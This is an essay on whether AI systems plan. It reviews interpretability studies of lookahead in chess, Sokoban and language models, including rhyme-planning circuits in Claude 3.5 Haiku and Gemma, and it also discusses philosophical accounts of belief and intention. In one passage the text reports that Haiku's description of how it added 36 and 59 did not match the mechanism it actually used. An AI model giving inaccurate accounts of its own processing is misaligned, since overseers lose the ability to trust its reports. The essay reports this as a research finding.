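In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes a research programme for working out a system's propositional attitudes from its algorithm, its internal activity and relevant facts about its surroundings. A propositional attitude is a state such as believing that something is the case, or wanting or intending it to be.

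Chalmers starts from a problem that the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974, which is how to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, given all the physical facts about him. Chalmers contrasts this with the behaviour-based programmes of Davidson and Dennett, which he says have gradually given way to approaches like Lewis's. Dennett's programme isn't purely behaviour-based, though, since he also accepts evidence from inside the body.

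Chalmers's main challenge to researchers is to build a "thought logging" system, which would keep a running record of an AI system's attitudes. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning. It judges, with 80 per cent confidence, that moving its queen to f8 will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. In the case of the trapped bishop, a reliable log of this kind would show whether the program was planning to capture the bishop.

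The log would have to record the program's attitude as well as the content. A program might represent the capture because it is aiming at it, expects it, or is considering a line of play that it will reject. Only the aim would be part of a plan to win the bishop. Chalmers notes that existing uses of probes apply to belief-like states and don't obviously extend to goals. A probe that detects a future capture therefore doesn't by itself show whether the program is aiming at it.

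Chalmers treats interpretationist accounts as theories on which a state's content depends on its use, meaning what the state leads the system to do. Other theories focus on what the state carries information about. He thinks information-based theories work well for perception, and that use-based theories do better with abstract concepts but often fail to settle exactly what a state represents. Many theorists now combine the two.

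He gives mechanisms a large role without adopting Fodor's architecture. He argues that a neural network can have propositional attitudes even if it has no language of thought and isn't built around beliefs and desires. He also proposes "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind, so even a thermostat can have a goal. In his view, "belief" has several meanings, and arguments about which states are really beliefs are partly verbal.

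### Is "plan" a deep concept or a shallow one?

If the dispute about plans is also partly verbal, it matters what people mean by "plan". Shevlin draws a distinction of degree between deep psychological concepts, which apply only to systems that work in a certain way inside, and shallow ones, which apply to systems that work in many different ways.

Shevlin illustrates this with aphantasia, a condition in which people, about 4 per cent of the population by some estimates, report having little or no mental imagery. They can still do tasks that other people do with mental images, such as rotating an object in the mind, and they are slower but more accurate. We say that they manage without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of it, which suggests that our concept of mental imagery includes something about the mechanism. Shevlin makes a similar comparison between "swim" and "fly". We normally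 say that aeroplanes fly, but not that submarines swim.

Shevlin considers belief and desire relatively shallow. If a friend avoids meat and campaigns against animal farming, we say she believes that eating meat is wrong, without having any particular mental episode in mind. He treats intention in much the same way. He argues that if we met aliens with an advanced civilisation and a biology unlike ours, we could hardly make sense of them without ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions to them. But he notes that realists like Fodor consider these states deep, so on their view a system could behave as if it had them and have none.

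Having a plan is close to having an intention, which suggests that "plan" is a shallow concept, meaning that it implies little about internal mechanisms. A woman who plans to retire at sixty still has that plan when she is asleep. We ascribe plans to people without asking whether they think in words, in pictures or on paper. A chess player with aphantasia, who can't picture the board after a move, can still plan to trap a bishop.

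The contrast between planning and improvising suggests that having a plan involves more than behaving in a way that fits one. Suppose two people give the same speech, word for word, but one prepared the ending and the other made it up as she went along. We would say that only the first had planned the ending. A chess player who pushes a pawn out of habit, and only then notices that she can take a bishop, will deny that she planned the capture. It would be odd to correct her by pointing out how well such a plan fits her moves.

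Someone who thinks the concept is shallow can answer that these people differ in what they would do. If we stopped the speakers halfway and asked how the speech ends, only one could tell us. This is a good answer for people, who can report their plans, but it helps less with a chess program that produces only moves, because we can't question it.

The best conclusion is that "plan" is deep in one respect and shallow in another. Shevlin borrows the cognitive scientist David Marr's distinction between the algorithm a system follows and the physical parts that carry it out. When we contrast planning with improvising, we care about the algorithm, particularly whether a later step helped determine an earlier one. We don't seem to care whether neurons or silicon chips run it. That supports a modest representationalism about the claim that a system planned a particular move. The looser claim that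 a system has a plan, as the sleeping woman does, is closer to an ordinary ascription of belief.

### What would refute the ascription?

Suppose the programmer reports that nothing in the chess program represents the capture of the bishop. On the instrumentalist and real-patterns readings, her report alone wouldn't refute the claim that the program plans to capture the bishop.

Someone who relies on program explanation would instead ask what produces the moves. If the pawn push, the king move and the capture came from unrelated entries in a table, the plan wouldn't explain the push. The plan might still explain it if a single general rule produced all three moves.

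A representationalist would withdraw the ascription if the program didn't represent the capture, or if it did but the representation had no influence on the push. A strict follower of Fodor would add that the representation must have sentence-like parts. Chalmers wouldn't require that, but he would want to know whether the program was aiming at the capture or merely considering it. On Goldstein and Levinstein's test, the ascription could also fail because of the program's behaviour. If the program stopped pursuing the bishop whenever someone entered the same position in a different notation, its representation of the capture might not guide it steadily enough to support the ascription.

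Representationalists would also keep some ascriptions of plans that fail to predict what the system does. The warehouse robot on the wet floor still represents the loading door and chooses each step to get there, so on their view it still has the plan.

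## What have researchers found inside systems that seem to plan?

Researchers have looked for plans inside networks that play chess, push boxes around a warehouse, write rhyming verse and find routes across a grid. In many studies, they only read a later step from the network's internal activity. In others, they change that activity and find an effect on the later step but not on the steps leading up to it. A lookahead mechanism would have to affect those earlier steps too.

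### Chess and Sokoban

A conventional chess engine looks ahead because its programmers wrote it that way. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained a network on position evaluations from one such engine, Stockfish, and had it choose moves without external search. Jenner and colleagues, citing this work, describe neural networks as arguably approaching grandmaster level. The program around the network doesn't try out continuations, but the network itself might still work through a line of play, or it might rely on patterns learned from positions Stockfish had already searched.

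Jenner and colleagues looked for internal lookahead in Leela. The full engine does search, so they studied only its policy network, which takes a position and proposes moves. This network has separate activations for each square of the board, so an experimenter can read or replace them one square at a time. According to Nainani and colleagues' summary of the probing result, linear classifiers could read out the best moves up to three ply ahead (a ply is one move by one player). Jenner and colleagues also used patching, and concluded that Leela uses lookahead in certain positions.

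Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar internal mechanisms for different distances. Cruz also found evidence that it considers several lines of play, not just one. The extent of the lookahead varied greatly between positions, so a study of only a few could easily make it look routine or absent. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's last layers sometimes override its lookahead. They suggest that something similar may happen in networks like the one trained on Stockfish's evaluations, because the architectures are alike.

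In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues (2025) found that activity in a Sokoban-playing network encodes the sequence of box moves needed to solve the puzzle. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network that carries its internal state over between steps. They found a representation that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps in advance. They describe it as causal, meaning it also helps produce those actions. The represented plan becomes longer and better over the first few steps.

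At the start of a level, this network sometimes paces in cycles. Taufeeque and colleagues found that pacing gives the network extra time to compute, and that training rewards this. From the behavior alone, an observer might think the network was stuck.

They also extended the network to puzzles much larger than those in its training, but only up to a point. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a 40-by-40-square level that the original network fails to solve. The activity that represents the boxes' movements fades, and the plan can't grow beyond 10 to 15 squares. A version with adjusted weights was halfway through the level at step 100.

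These studies don't show that networks generally learn the method a person would expect. In contrast, Sandmann and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general algorithm.

### How circuit tracing works

Researchers who study chess networks know roughly what reasoning to look for, because people and conventional engines already work through future moves, but a language model could be aiming at any of thousands of words. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used circuit tracing, which doesn't require the researcher to guess the target in advance.

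A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its MLP layers process the information at each token. The neurons in the MLP layers are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to use units called features to reproduce the output of the MLP layers. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

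To study one prompt, the researchers replace the neurons with the features. Because the features don't reproduce the original activity exactly, the researchers add correction terms for the difference. They also copy the pattern of attention from the original run. They can then calculate how strongly each feature promotes later features and, eventually, the output. Finally, they remove the features that contribute little and group similar ones by hand. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, shows the route from prompt to answer.

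The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The researchers tested it by suppressing or boosting groups of features in Haiku itself. For example, they asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph showed a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

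Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Because the method copies the model's attention patterns, it doesn't show why the model attended to one token and not another. The researchers chose their examples from the cases that worked, and they present them as proof that certain mechanisms exist.

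### A rabbit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected to find that the model wrote most of the line before it selected a rhyming word.

Researchers traced the circuit back from "rabbit" and found important features that were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The word "it" activated features for its sound, which then activated features for two possible endings to the line, "rabbit" and "habit".

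The interventions showed that Haiku used the features at the line break to choose the final word. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, endings such as "habit" became more likely. Suppressing both candidates and inserting a "green" feature found in another poem also changed the final word, but only when they did this at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" and "green", and Haiku ended the line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases.

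The most important evidence for lookahead comes from the words before the rhyme. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted other features that are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku replaced the comparison with wording that suited "habit", such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they inserted "green" after a line about moonlight, Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In these cases, a representation of the last word helped determine the words that led to it.

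With "rabbit" inserted, Haiku ended one of its lines with "a timid hare". This suggests that the feature represents something about the animal as well as the word, although one line is weak evidence.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They say the transcoder may have missed the features in the other poems, or Haiku may not always plan. Other researchers can't easily find out which, because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights.

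Asking Haiku how it works isn't a reliable alternative. In another experiment, it added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. They say that a model learns to give such explanations by imitating the ones in its training data, which is a different process from learning to add.

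### Gemma completes the same couplet

Nainani and colleagues gave the same opening to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google whose weights are public. The version trained to follow instructions wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit," which, like Haiku's line, made sense and rhymed.

The researchers looked for a feature that met both of their criteria for planning. It had to point to a later token and influence the text leading up to it. They counted a feature as pointing to a token if that token was among the ten or so that the feature promoted most strongly.

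Testing every feature separately would take too long, so the researchers first looked for a smaller circuit behind each prediction. These circuits contained 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of a feature, a layer and a token, enough to recover at least 60 per cent of the model's prediction. The researchers kept the combinations that pointed to a future token, then suppressed related ones together at several strengths.

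Nothing in Gemma met both criteria at any point in the line. The researchers then examined the circuit for "habit" by hand. One group of its features represented sounds such as "et", and another represented compulsion and responded to phrases such as "had to grab". The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last word, and suppressing them didn't change the words before it. The researchers' working hypothesis is that cues from sound and meaning combined late to select the rhyme.

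Besides finding no planning mechanism in Gemma, Nainani and colleagues describe another mechanism that produces the rhyme without lookahead. Judging by their output, the two models seem to have solved the same problem, but internally Haiku had candidate endings at the line break and used one to shape the line, while Gemma seems to have selected its ending only on reaching it.

The comparison is imperfect because the two models wrote different lines and the researchers used different tools. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features, while the set for Gemma had roughly 416,000 (about 16,000 in each of 26 layers), and a smaller set may miss more. Nainani and colleagues studied only the output of Gemma's MLP layers, using features that other researchers had trained on the version of the model without instruction training. They also tested for a particular future word, so they might not have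 counted it as planning if Gemma had prepared only to end on a certain sound. The detailed evidence that Gemma improvises comes from this single couplet.

Gemma did meet the criteria on some programming problems. Nainani and colleagues took the first 60 problems from a standard set that the instruction-trained version could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not put the other 36 in either class. One of the planning cases was a function for the *n*th tetrahedral number, for which Gemma used the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. When Gemma was about to write the formula's first bracket, a feature was already promoting the "2" in (*n* + 2). When the researchers suppressed this feature, Gemma used a different method, which failed the tests.

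The version without instruction training solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. This might mean that it plans less well, or that the planning problems were harder. The tetrahedral case gives some support to the first explanation. This version also had a feature that promoted a minus sign from a wrong formula. Suppressing that feature led the model to the correct formula, which suggests that a model can meet the criteria for planning and still plan towards a mistake.

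### Preparing for the next word

Hanna and Ameisen asked when planning appears as models get larger. They studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In their main task, the model must choose between "a" and "an" before naming an occupation.

Only the largest model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it. The two smallest always wrote "a". In a related task, some of the smaller models could work out the answer but didn't prepare for it, and wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

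The researchers then changed the features for the upcoming word, such as "accountant". Setting these features to zero made the successful models less likely to choose "an" correctly, and multiplying them by five made the failing models much more likely to do so. Multiplying randomly chosen features as a control didn't help. The effects were almost zero when the right answer was "a", the more common article.

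The "accountant" features might promote "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. To test this, the researchers changed the "accountant" features but froze all the others. Freezing them made the effect much weaker, so the planned word must work partly through other features, including ones that promote "an". This is good evidence of a lookahead mechanism, although it covers only one word.

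### Looking back for a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen next gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of couplets. The largest model produced a full rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. In the larger models, the circuits showed little planning at the start of the second line. As that line neared its end, features that detect this directed attention back to the end of the first line, where the models picked up the rhyming sound.

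To see whether the rhyme also shaped the words leading up to it, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from another couplet. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, and the words before it often changed too.

But a changed line may not lead to the new rhyme any better than the original. The researchers removed the last word from both the original and the altered lines, then had the model complete them while they kept pushing it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme equally often with both. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models engage in forward planning, in which an early representation brings about a later word, but show little backward planning, in which that representation also shapes the words leading up to it. They did find a few features that seemed to prepare short phrases such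 as "in the night".

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 models from four families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, on ten groups of rhymes. For a pair of groups, they averaged the model's activity at the end of lines with one rhyme and subtracted the average for the other. They then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activity at a single token. This method, called steering, takes much less computation than training a transcoder.

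In one example, Gemma-2-9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In all 23 models, they could change the rhyme by steering at the last word of the first line, although this worked less well in the models that were worst at rhyming.

They tested for backward planning by removing the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then asking the model to fill in the missing word. In all the models, the word it chose belonged to the original rhyme group more often than chance, so the remaining words alone must have contained some hint of the rhyme. When the models had been steered toward a new rhyme, the lines they wrote gave similar results for that rhyme.

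The two tests may disagree partly because Hanna and Ameisen kept supplying information about the rhyme while the model chose the last word, which could hide a small contribution from the earlier words. Maar and colleagues removed that information, so their test could detect a weaker contribution. But their test doesn't show how early the preparation began, because a model could pass by choosing a suitable adjective just before the rhyme.

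Maar and colleagues also examined how the rhyme influences the words that Gemma-2-9B writes before it. Attention heads are components that fetch information from other tokens, and two of the model's heads fetch it from the end of the first line. The researchers patched in the activity that these two heads had under steering, but didn't steer the rest of the model. In four couplets, this recovered between 59 and 93 per cent of the steering's effect on the model's preference between two continuations. In one case, the preference shifted from "every trick" towards "sun and rain". In these four examples, then, two heads could carry much of the rhyme's influence on earlier words.

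### Where the rhyme is stored

In Anthropic's Haiku model, researchers found representations of the planned rhyme words at the line break. But a model can rhyme without storing anything there if it keeps attending to the last word of the first line. A person writing a couplet can do the same by rereading the first line when they reach the end of the second.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguish planning-compatible representations from causally active planning sites. A place in the model has a planning-compatible representation if a probe can predict the coming rhyme substantially better from the activity there than from activity elsewhere. It is a causally active planning site if replacing its activity with activity from a line with a different rhyme substantially shifts the output towards the other line's rhyme. Ma and Rui looked for both in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3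 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

Ma and Rui trained the probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200. The largest model in each family had a clear planning-compatible representation at the line break. In Gemma-3, the probe did better at the line break than at the first word of the second line, by 11 percentage points in the smallest model and 38 in the largest. As a control, they trained similar probes on ordinary text. Those probes' predictions eight tokens ahead were no better than guesses based on word frequency, so the result for couplets doesn't seem to reflect a general ability to read future words from any text.

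Patching gave very different results. In one test, Ma and Rui replaced the activity in every layer at either the last word or the line break, using five pairs of prompts and 20 samples from each. The table shows how often the model then produced the other rhyme.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
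| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Ma and Rui found that activity at the line break affected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. When they patched the model's layers one at a time, the influence on the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Patching the line break worked best at layer 33, where it produced the other rhyme 63 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 48 to 78). Five attention heads carried most of the information from the last word to the line break. Patching only the route through these heads produced the other rhyme 57 per cent of the time, while patching random sets of heads had no effect.

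The results for Qwen and Llama are a clear case of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't seem to use. Ma and Rui suggest that information from the rhyme word may be present at the line break simply because the model attends to that word there, even though later computations don't use it.

Model size alone doesn't explain which models use the line break. Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect there in Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test, but almost none in Llama-3.1-70B. A model without a site at the line break may still plan. Maar and colleagues count the effect of steering at the last word as evidence of planning, whereas Ma and Rui describe the models that depend on that word as conditioning on it throughout the line.

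Even in Gemma-3-27B, the patching experiments are only partial evidence of planning. Ma and Rui measured whether the rhyme changed, but didn't test whether the words before it led up to it. Evidence that they did comes from the missing-word test by Maar and colleagues, which included the same model. Ma and Rui also acknowledge that the activity they insert might influence the rhyme even if the model doesn't normally use that activity at that position.

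### An agent on a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a longer task than writing a rhyme, in which an agent has to cross a grid to reach a goal square. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. It saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

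The researchers first tested the agent's behaviour. The agent chose fewer optimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But it picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of the runs without a door. In those runs, 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key.

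They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the agent's activity before it began to reason. The best probe identified about 75 per cent of squares correctly on 11 by 11 grids, compared with 39 per cent for a linear probe. The reconstructed maps were blurred, but on average they showed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

The researchers used these maps to check whether the agent's bad moves made sense given its own picture of the grid. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. The researchers take this as a sign that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But the figure needs a baseline for comparison. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so even a map with things in the wrong places would make some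 wrong moves look optimal.

Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 66 per cent of the time using activity recorded after the agent had reasoned, compared with 42 per cent using activity recorded before. For longer sequences, the probe did better with the earlier activity, predicting all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, against about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the model's activity represents from the overall route towards the next action.

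To reduce the risk that the probe was finding routes itself, the researchers made it predict all ten moves together, so that it couldn't build later predictions on earlier ones. They also compared probes of different sizes. If the probes were solving the mazes, the largest should have consistently done best, but it didn't. However, random guessing is an easy standard to beat, because real routes often continue in the same direction for several squares.

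The causal evidence is much weaker. Arghal and colleagues patched in activity from grids where they had moved the agent or the goal. The agent's choices changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or just before the agent gave its move. Patching single layers at the tokens their probes had read had no effect. They therefore leave open whether the agent uses the maps and routes their probes recovered.

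### Reading a plan and failing to read one

Some researchers define planning so that successful decoding is enough to establish it. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) say that a model plans at the scale of a paragraph if information about the paragraph can be decoded from the model's activity before the paragraph is written. They recorded a small Llama model's activity at a paragraph break and used two methods to turn it into text.

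The results resembled the real next paragraph with average similarity scores of 0.43 and 0.55. A model given nothing scored 0.20, and one given the paragraph's first five tokens scored 0.50. The activity therefore held about as much information about the paragraph as those five tokens. In another model, Gemma-2-9B, information about the next topic was weak until the paragraph break, a pattern Pochinkov and colleagues call relatively myopic. By Hanna and Ameisen's definition, none of this would count as planning without evidence that the information shapes the text leading up to its target.

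A failure to find information inside a model is also hard to interpret. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for information about routes that a language model could have taken but didn't. Finding it would suggest that the model had represented an alternative, but not that it had compared that alternative with the route it took. In the first experiment, the probe scored 2 per cent on 293 pairs of cases, compared with 19.5 per cent for a method that used only the text and the model's choice.

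A follow-up experiment showed that a probe that could identify the chosen route could sometimes get the other right by elimination, so even a high score might not have shown that the model represented the other route. Sion then built pairs of cases that ruled out this shortcut. The new probe was right 52.1 per cent of the time, which was not statistically significantly different from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The experiment had passed its checks that the probe could detect a signal, but Sion doesn't conclude that the model had no representation of the other route. The result applies only to the probe and activity tested, and the information could be somewhere else or in a form that this probe can't detect.

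## Should finding a lookahead mechanism strengthen the ascription?

Researchers seem to have found lookahead mechanisms in Leela and in the largest Qwen-3 model. For a representationalist, such a finding directly supports ascribing a plan, but for an interpretationist it matters only if it changes what they should expect the system to do or which plan they should ascribe.

### A robot that has never met a blocked aisle

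A warehouse robot has carried a thousand parcels to the loading door by the same route, and nobody has ever blocked its way. Its engineers think that it either looks ahead or follows a memorised routine, and they give each possibility a probability of 0.5. If it looks ahead, they expect it to find another route around a blocked aisle with probability 0.9. If it follows a routine, they put the chance at 0.2, since it might still blunder past the obstacle. Their forecast that it will find another route is therefore

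0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

The engineers then look inside. They find activity that seems to represent the last turn of the route, and they change it while the robot is still at the start. If the robot uses the last turn to choose the first one, its first turn should change to suit. They think this signal would appear with probability 0.8 if the robot looks ahead, because they may have altered the wrong activity, and 0.1 if it follows a routine, because the alteration might upset its steering in some other way. The signal appears, and Bayes' rule gives

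P(lookahead | signal) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89.

The new forecast is 0.89 × 0.9 + 0.11 × 0.2, or about 0.82. The engineers are now much more confident about a situation nobody has tried. An interpretationist should welcome this, because someone who ascribes a plan expects the system to try another route when the first one fails.

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the robot works in one of these two ways. It also assumes that once the engineers know which way it works, the signal adds no information about detours. The 0.9 also needs evidence, presumably from watching other robots that look ahead. Lookahead that works on ordinary trips might fail when the route changes, much as the Sokoban network's plans faded on a very large level. If robots with lookahead found a detour only half the time, the signal would raise the forecast from 0.35 to just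 0.47.

Evidence from a probe would strengthen the ascription less. Suppose the engineers had only trained a probe to read the last turn from the robot's activity at the start. A robot that follows a memorised route might also store the last turn, so the probe could succeed with probability 0.8 if the robot looks ahead and 0.6 if it follows the memorised route. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) describes language models in which a probe can read what a message's sender was trying to accomplish, even when the model answers only the literal words. Within a single model, this information is readable several layers before it affects the output.

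The engineers could also block an aisle and leave the robot's internal mechanism alone. The table compares the options, assuming that each detour is independent of the others once the mechanism is known.

| What the engineers observe | Probability of lookahead | Forecast for the next blocked aisle |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| The probe reads the last turn | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| The robot finds one detour | 0.82 | 0.77 |
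| Changing the last turn changes the first | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| The robot finds two detours | 0.95 | 0.87 |

Two successful detours are better evidence than the signal, and setting out a couple of crates may take less effort than a month of work on the network. Looking inside the network is most useful when the engineers can't easily create the situation they want to predict.

### When there are plenty of blocked aisles

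Now suppose the engineers block an aisle on 20 trips, and the robot finds another route on 18 of them. The simple routine would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of doing at least this well. If lookahead were the only alternative, the engineers would have discovered the mechanism from behaviour alone.

But they left out the possibility that the robot has a stored detour for each aisle, which would also let it get round an obstacle nine times out of ten. Suppose that, after the 20 trips, the engineers consider lookahead and stored detours equally likely, and that the signal is again eight times as likely under lookahead. Finding the signal raises the probability of lookahead from 0.5 to 0.89, as before, but their forecast for the next blocked aisle stays at 0.9.

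For an interpretationist, the finding adds almost nothing to what the blocked trips had shown. It might still help predict the robot's movements in conditions unlike any of the 20, such as two blocked aisles at once or a new building, but the engineers could test those too, and each test would leave fewer conditions where the finding could help. But a representationalist who thinks that planning requires lookahead could ascribe the plan with a confidence of only 0.5 after the 20 trips, however well the ascription predicted the robot's movements, and the signal removes most of that doubt.

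Enough behavioural evidence can make finding a lookahead mechanism redundant if the mechanism is only evidence of a plan, but not if having the mechanism is part of what it is to have a plan.

### Which plan is it?

A mechanism might also help the engineers choose between two plans that fit the record equally well. Suppose a lorry has been waiting at the loading door on every trip. The robot might be planning to reach the door or to reach the lorry. If the route changes when the engineers alter the activity that represents the lorry's position, but not when they alter the activity that represents the door, they should favour the plan to reach the lorry. They should also expect the robot to go to the lorry if the lorry parks somewhere else.

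An interpretationist can use this finding because the two ascriptions lead to different predictions, even though nobody has tested them yet. Moving the lorry would show which predictions are right, without any neuroscience. When two ascriptions would remain equally good however long we watched the robot, knowing the mechanism gives us no prediction that distinguishes them, and only a representationalist can use it to say which plan the robot has.

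It is harder to work out what a plan is about when the evidence is a feature in a language model. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use "feature" both for a part of the network and for what that part represents. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content.

In the couplet experiment, the vehicle was a group of features that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "rabbit". These might represent the animal, the word or just an ending that rhymes with "grab it". The last option looks unlikely, because suppressing the features made Haiku write "habit", which rhymes just as well. Distinguishing the word from the animal would take further tests, such as checking whether the same features affect what Haiku writes about burrows and carrots when the word "rabbit" would be out of place.

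Iwan Williams, first author of *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, considers this problem more generally in the abstract of a 2026 paper, which appears on his PhilPeople page. He argues that a model trained only on text might represent things in the real world, partly because relations among its internal states match relations among those things. But he adds that researchers would first have to rule out more modest interpretations of the same states. For a plan, that means ruling out that the model is aiming only at a certain string of letters.

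The labels that researchers try can also affect what they find. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give the example of the Othello-playing network. Probes for black and white pieces gave very different results from probes for the current player's and the opponent's pieces. A researcher who tried only the first pair of labels could easily misjudge how the network represents the board.

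### Naming a feature after the behaviour

Citing a lookahead mechanism as evidence of planning can be circular. Suppose a researcher reads a good rhyming couplet and thinks the model must have planned the ending. She searches for activity that promotes the last word, finds some, and labels it "the planned word". If she then cites the planned word as evidence that the model planned, she is only restating her interpretation of the couplet in more technical language.

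In the robot example, the signal was good evidence because it was eight times as likely under lookahead as under the routine. If the engineers would have called some piece of activity a plan whichever way the robot worked, finding "a plan" would have been equally likely under both hypotheses, and the probability of lookahead would have stayed at 0.5.

Researchers sometimes call an internal state an intention before testing whether it is one. *Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) describes text generation as a projection from a high-dimensional "intention space" inside the model to a single sequence of words, and proposes measures of this space, including how much information can be recovered from it. The measures may be useful, but the name is not evidence that the model plans. A model that improvised every word would also have a rich internal state before each one, and so would have an intention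 space by this definition.

Researchers usually need to know what a system does before they can work out what its parts contribute. Using behaviour to identify a mechanism isn't circular if the finding could have turned out otherwise. Nainani and colleagues set out their criteria for planning in advance, and Gemma didn't meet them on a couplet that looked as well planned as Haiku's. Researchers can also identify a feature in one set of texts and use it to predict what will happen in another. If the "rabbit" features had activated at the line break but had no effect on the words before the rhyme, the label "planned word" would have been wrong, and the experiment could have shown this.

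Naming features also encourages people to expect each plan to correspond to one identifiable thing inside the system. This is sometimes roughly true of other states. In some language models, a single direction in the activity reliably makes the model refuse a request, so a researcher can replace "it has decided to refuse" with a measurement of one variable. But a plan might consist of several simpler states, or a model might store the same plan in different forms depending on the wording of the prompt. A plan might also depend on how the whole process is organised. A chess program that searches through continuations may prefer the pawn push because of the entire search, without any single entry in its memory recording that the push is better.

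The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made a similar point with the example of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the University is. The visitor has already seen it, because the University is the way those places are organised. A researcher who traces how a program chooses its moves and then looks for the plan as an extra component may be making the same mistake.

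So the inference from "this activity represents a later word and affects an earlier one" to "the model has a plan" always needs justification. A representationalist justifies it with an account of what plans are, and an interpretationist with experience that systems with such mechanisms behave as planners do. In the robot example, the 0.9 figure justified the inference, and the engineers could only have learned that figure from behaviour.

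### How much like an intention?

Williams has tried to make this step less vague. In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, he compares two kinds of internal representation with five properties that philosophers associate with human intentions. He draws heavily on the philosopher Michael Bratman when he explains the comparison in *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, a 2026 interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast.

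An intention has a directive function: it serves to bring something about, whereas a belief represents how things are. An intention can also concern the distant future, leave details open, and guide further planning. Finally, it involves commitment, which Carruthers describes in *The Will* as a tendency of intentions to sustain themselves and to rule out consideration of competing options.

One of Williams's candidates is the function vector, a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) extracts these vectors from a small number of attention heads. For example, if a prompt lists pairs such as "rich, poor" and "big, small" and ends with "up", a language model will usually continue with "down". Inserting the vector for opposites while a model processes the word "common", with no examples,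 makes the model answer "rare".

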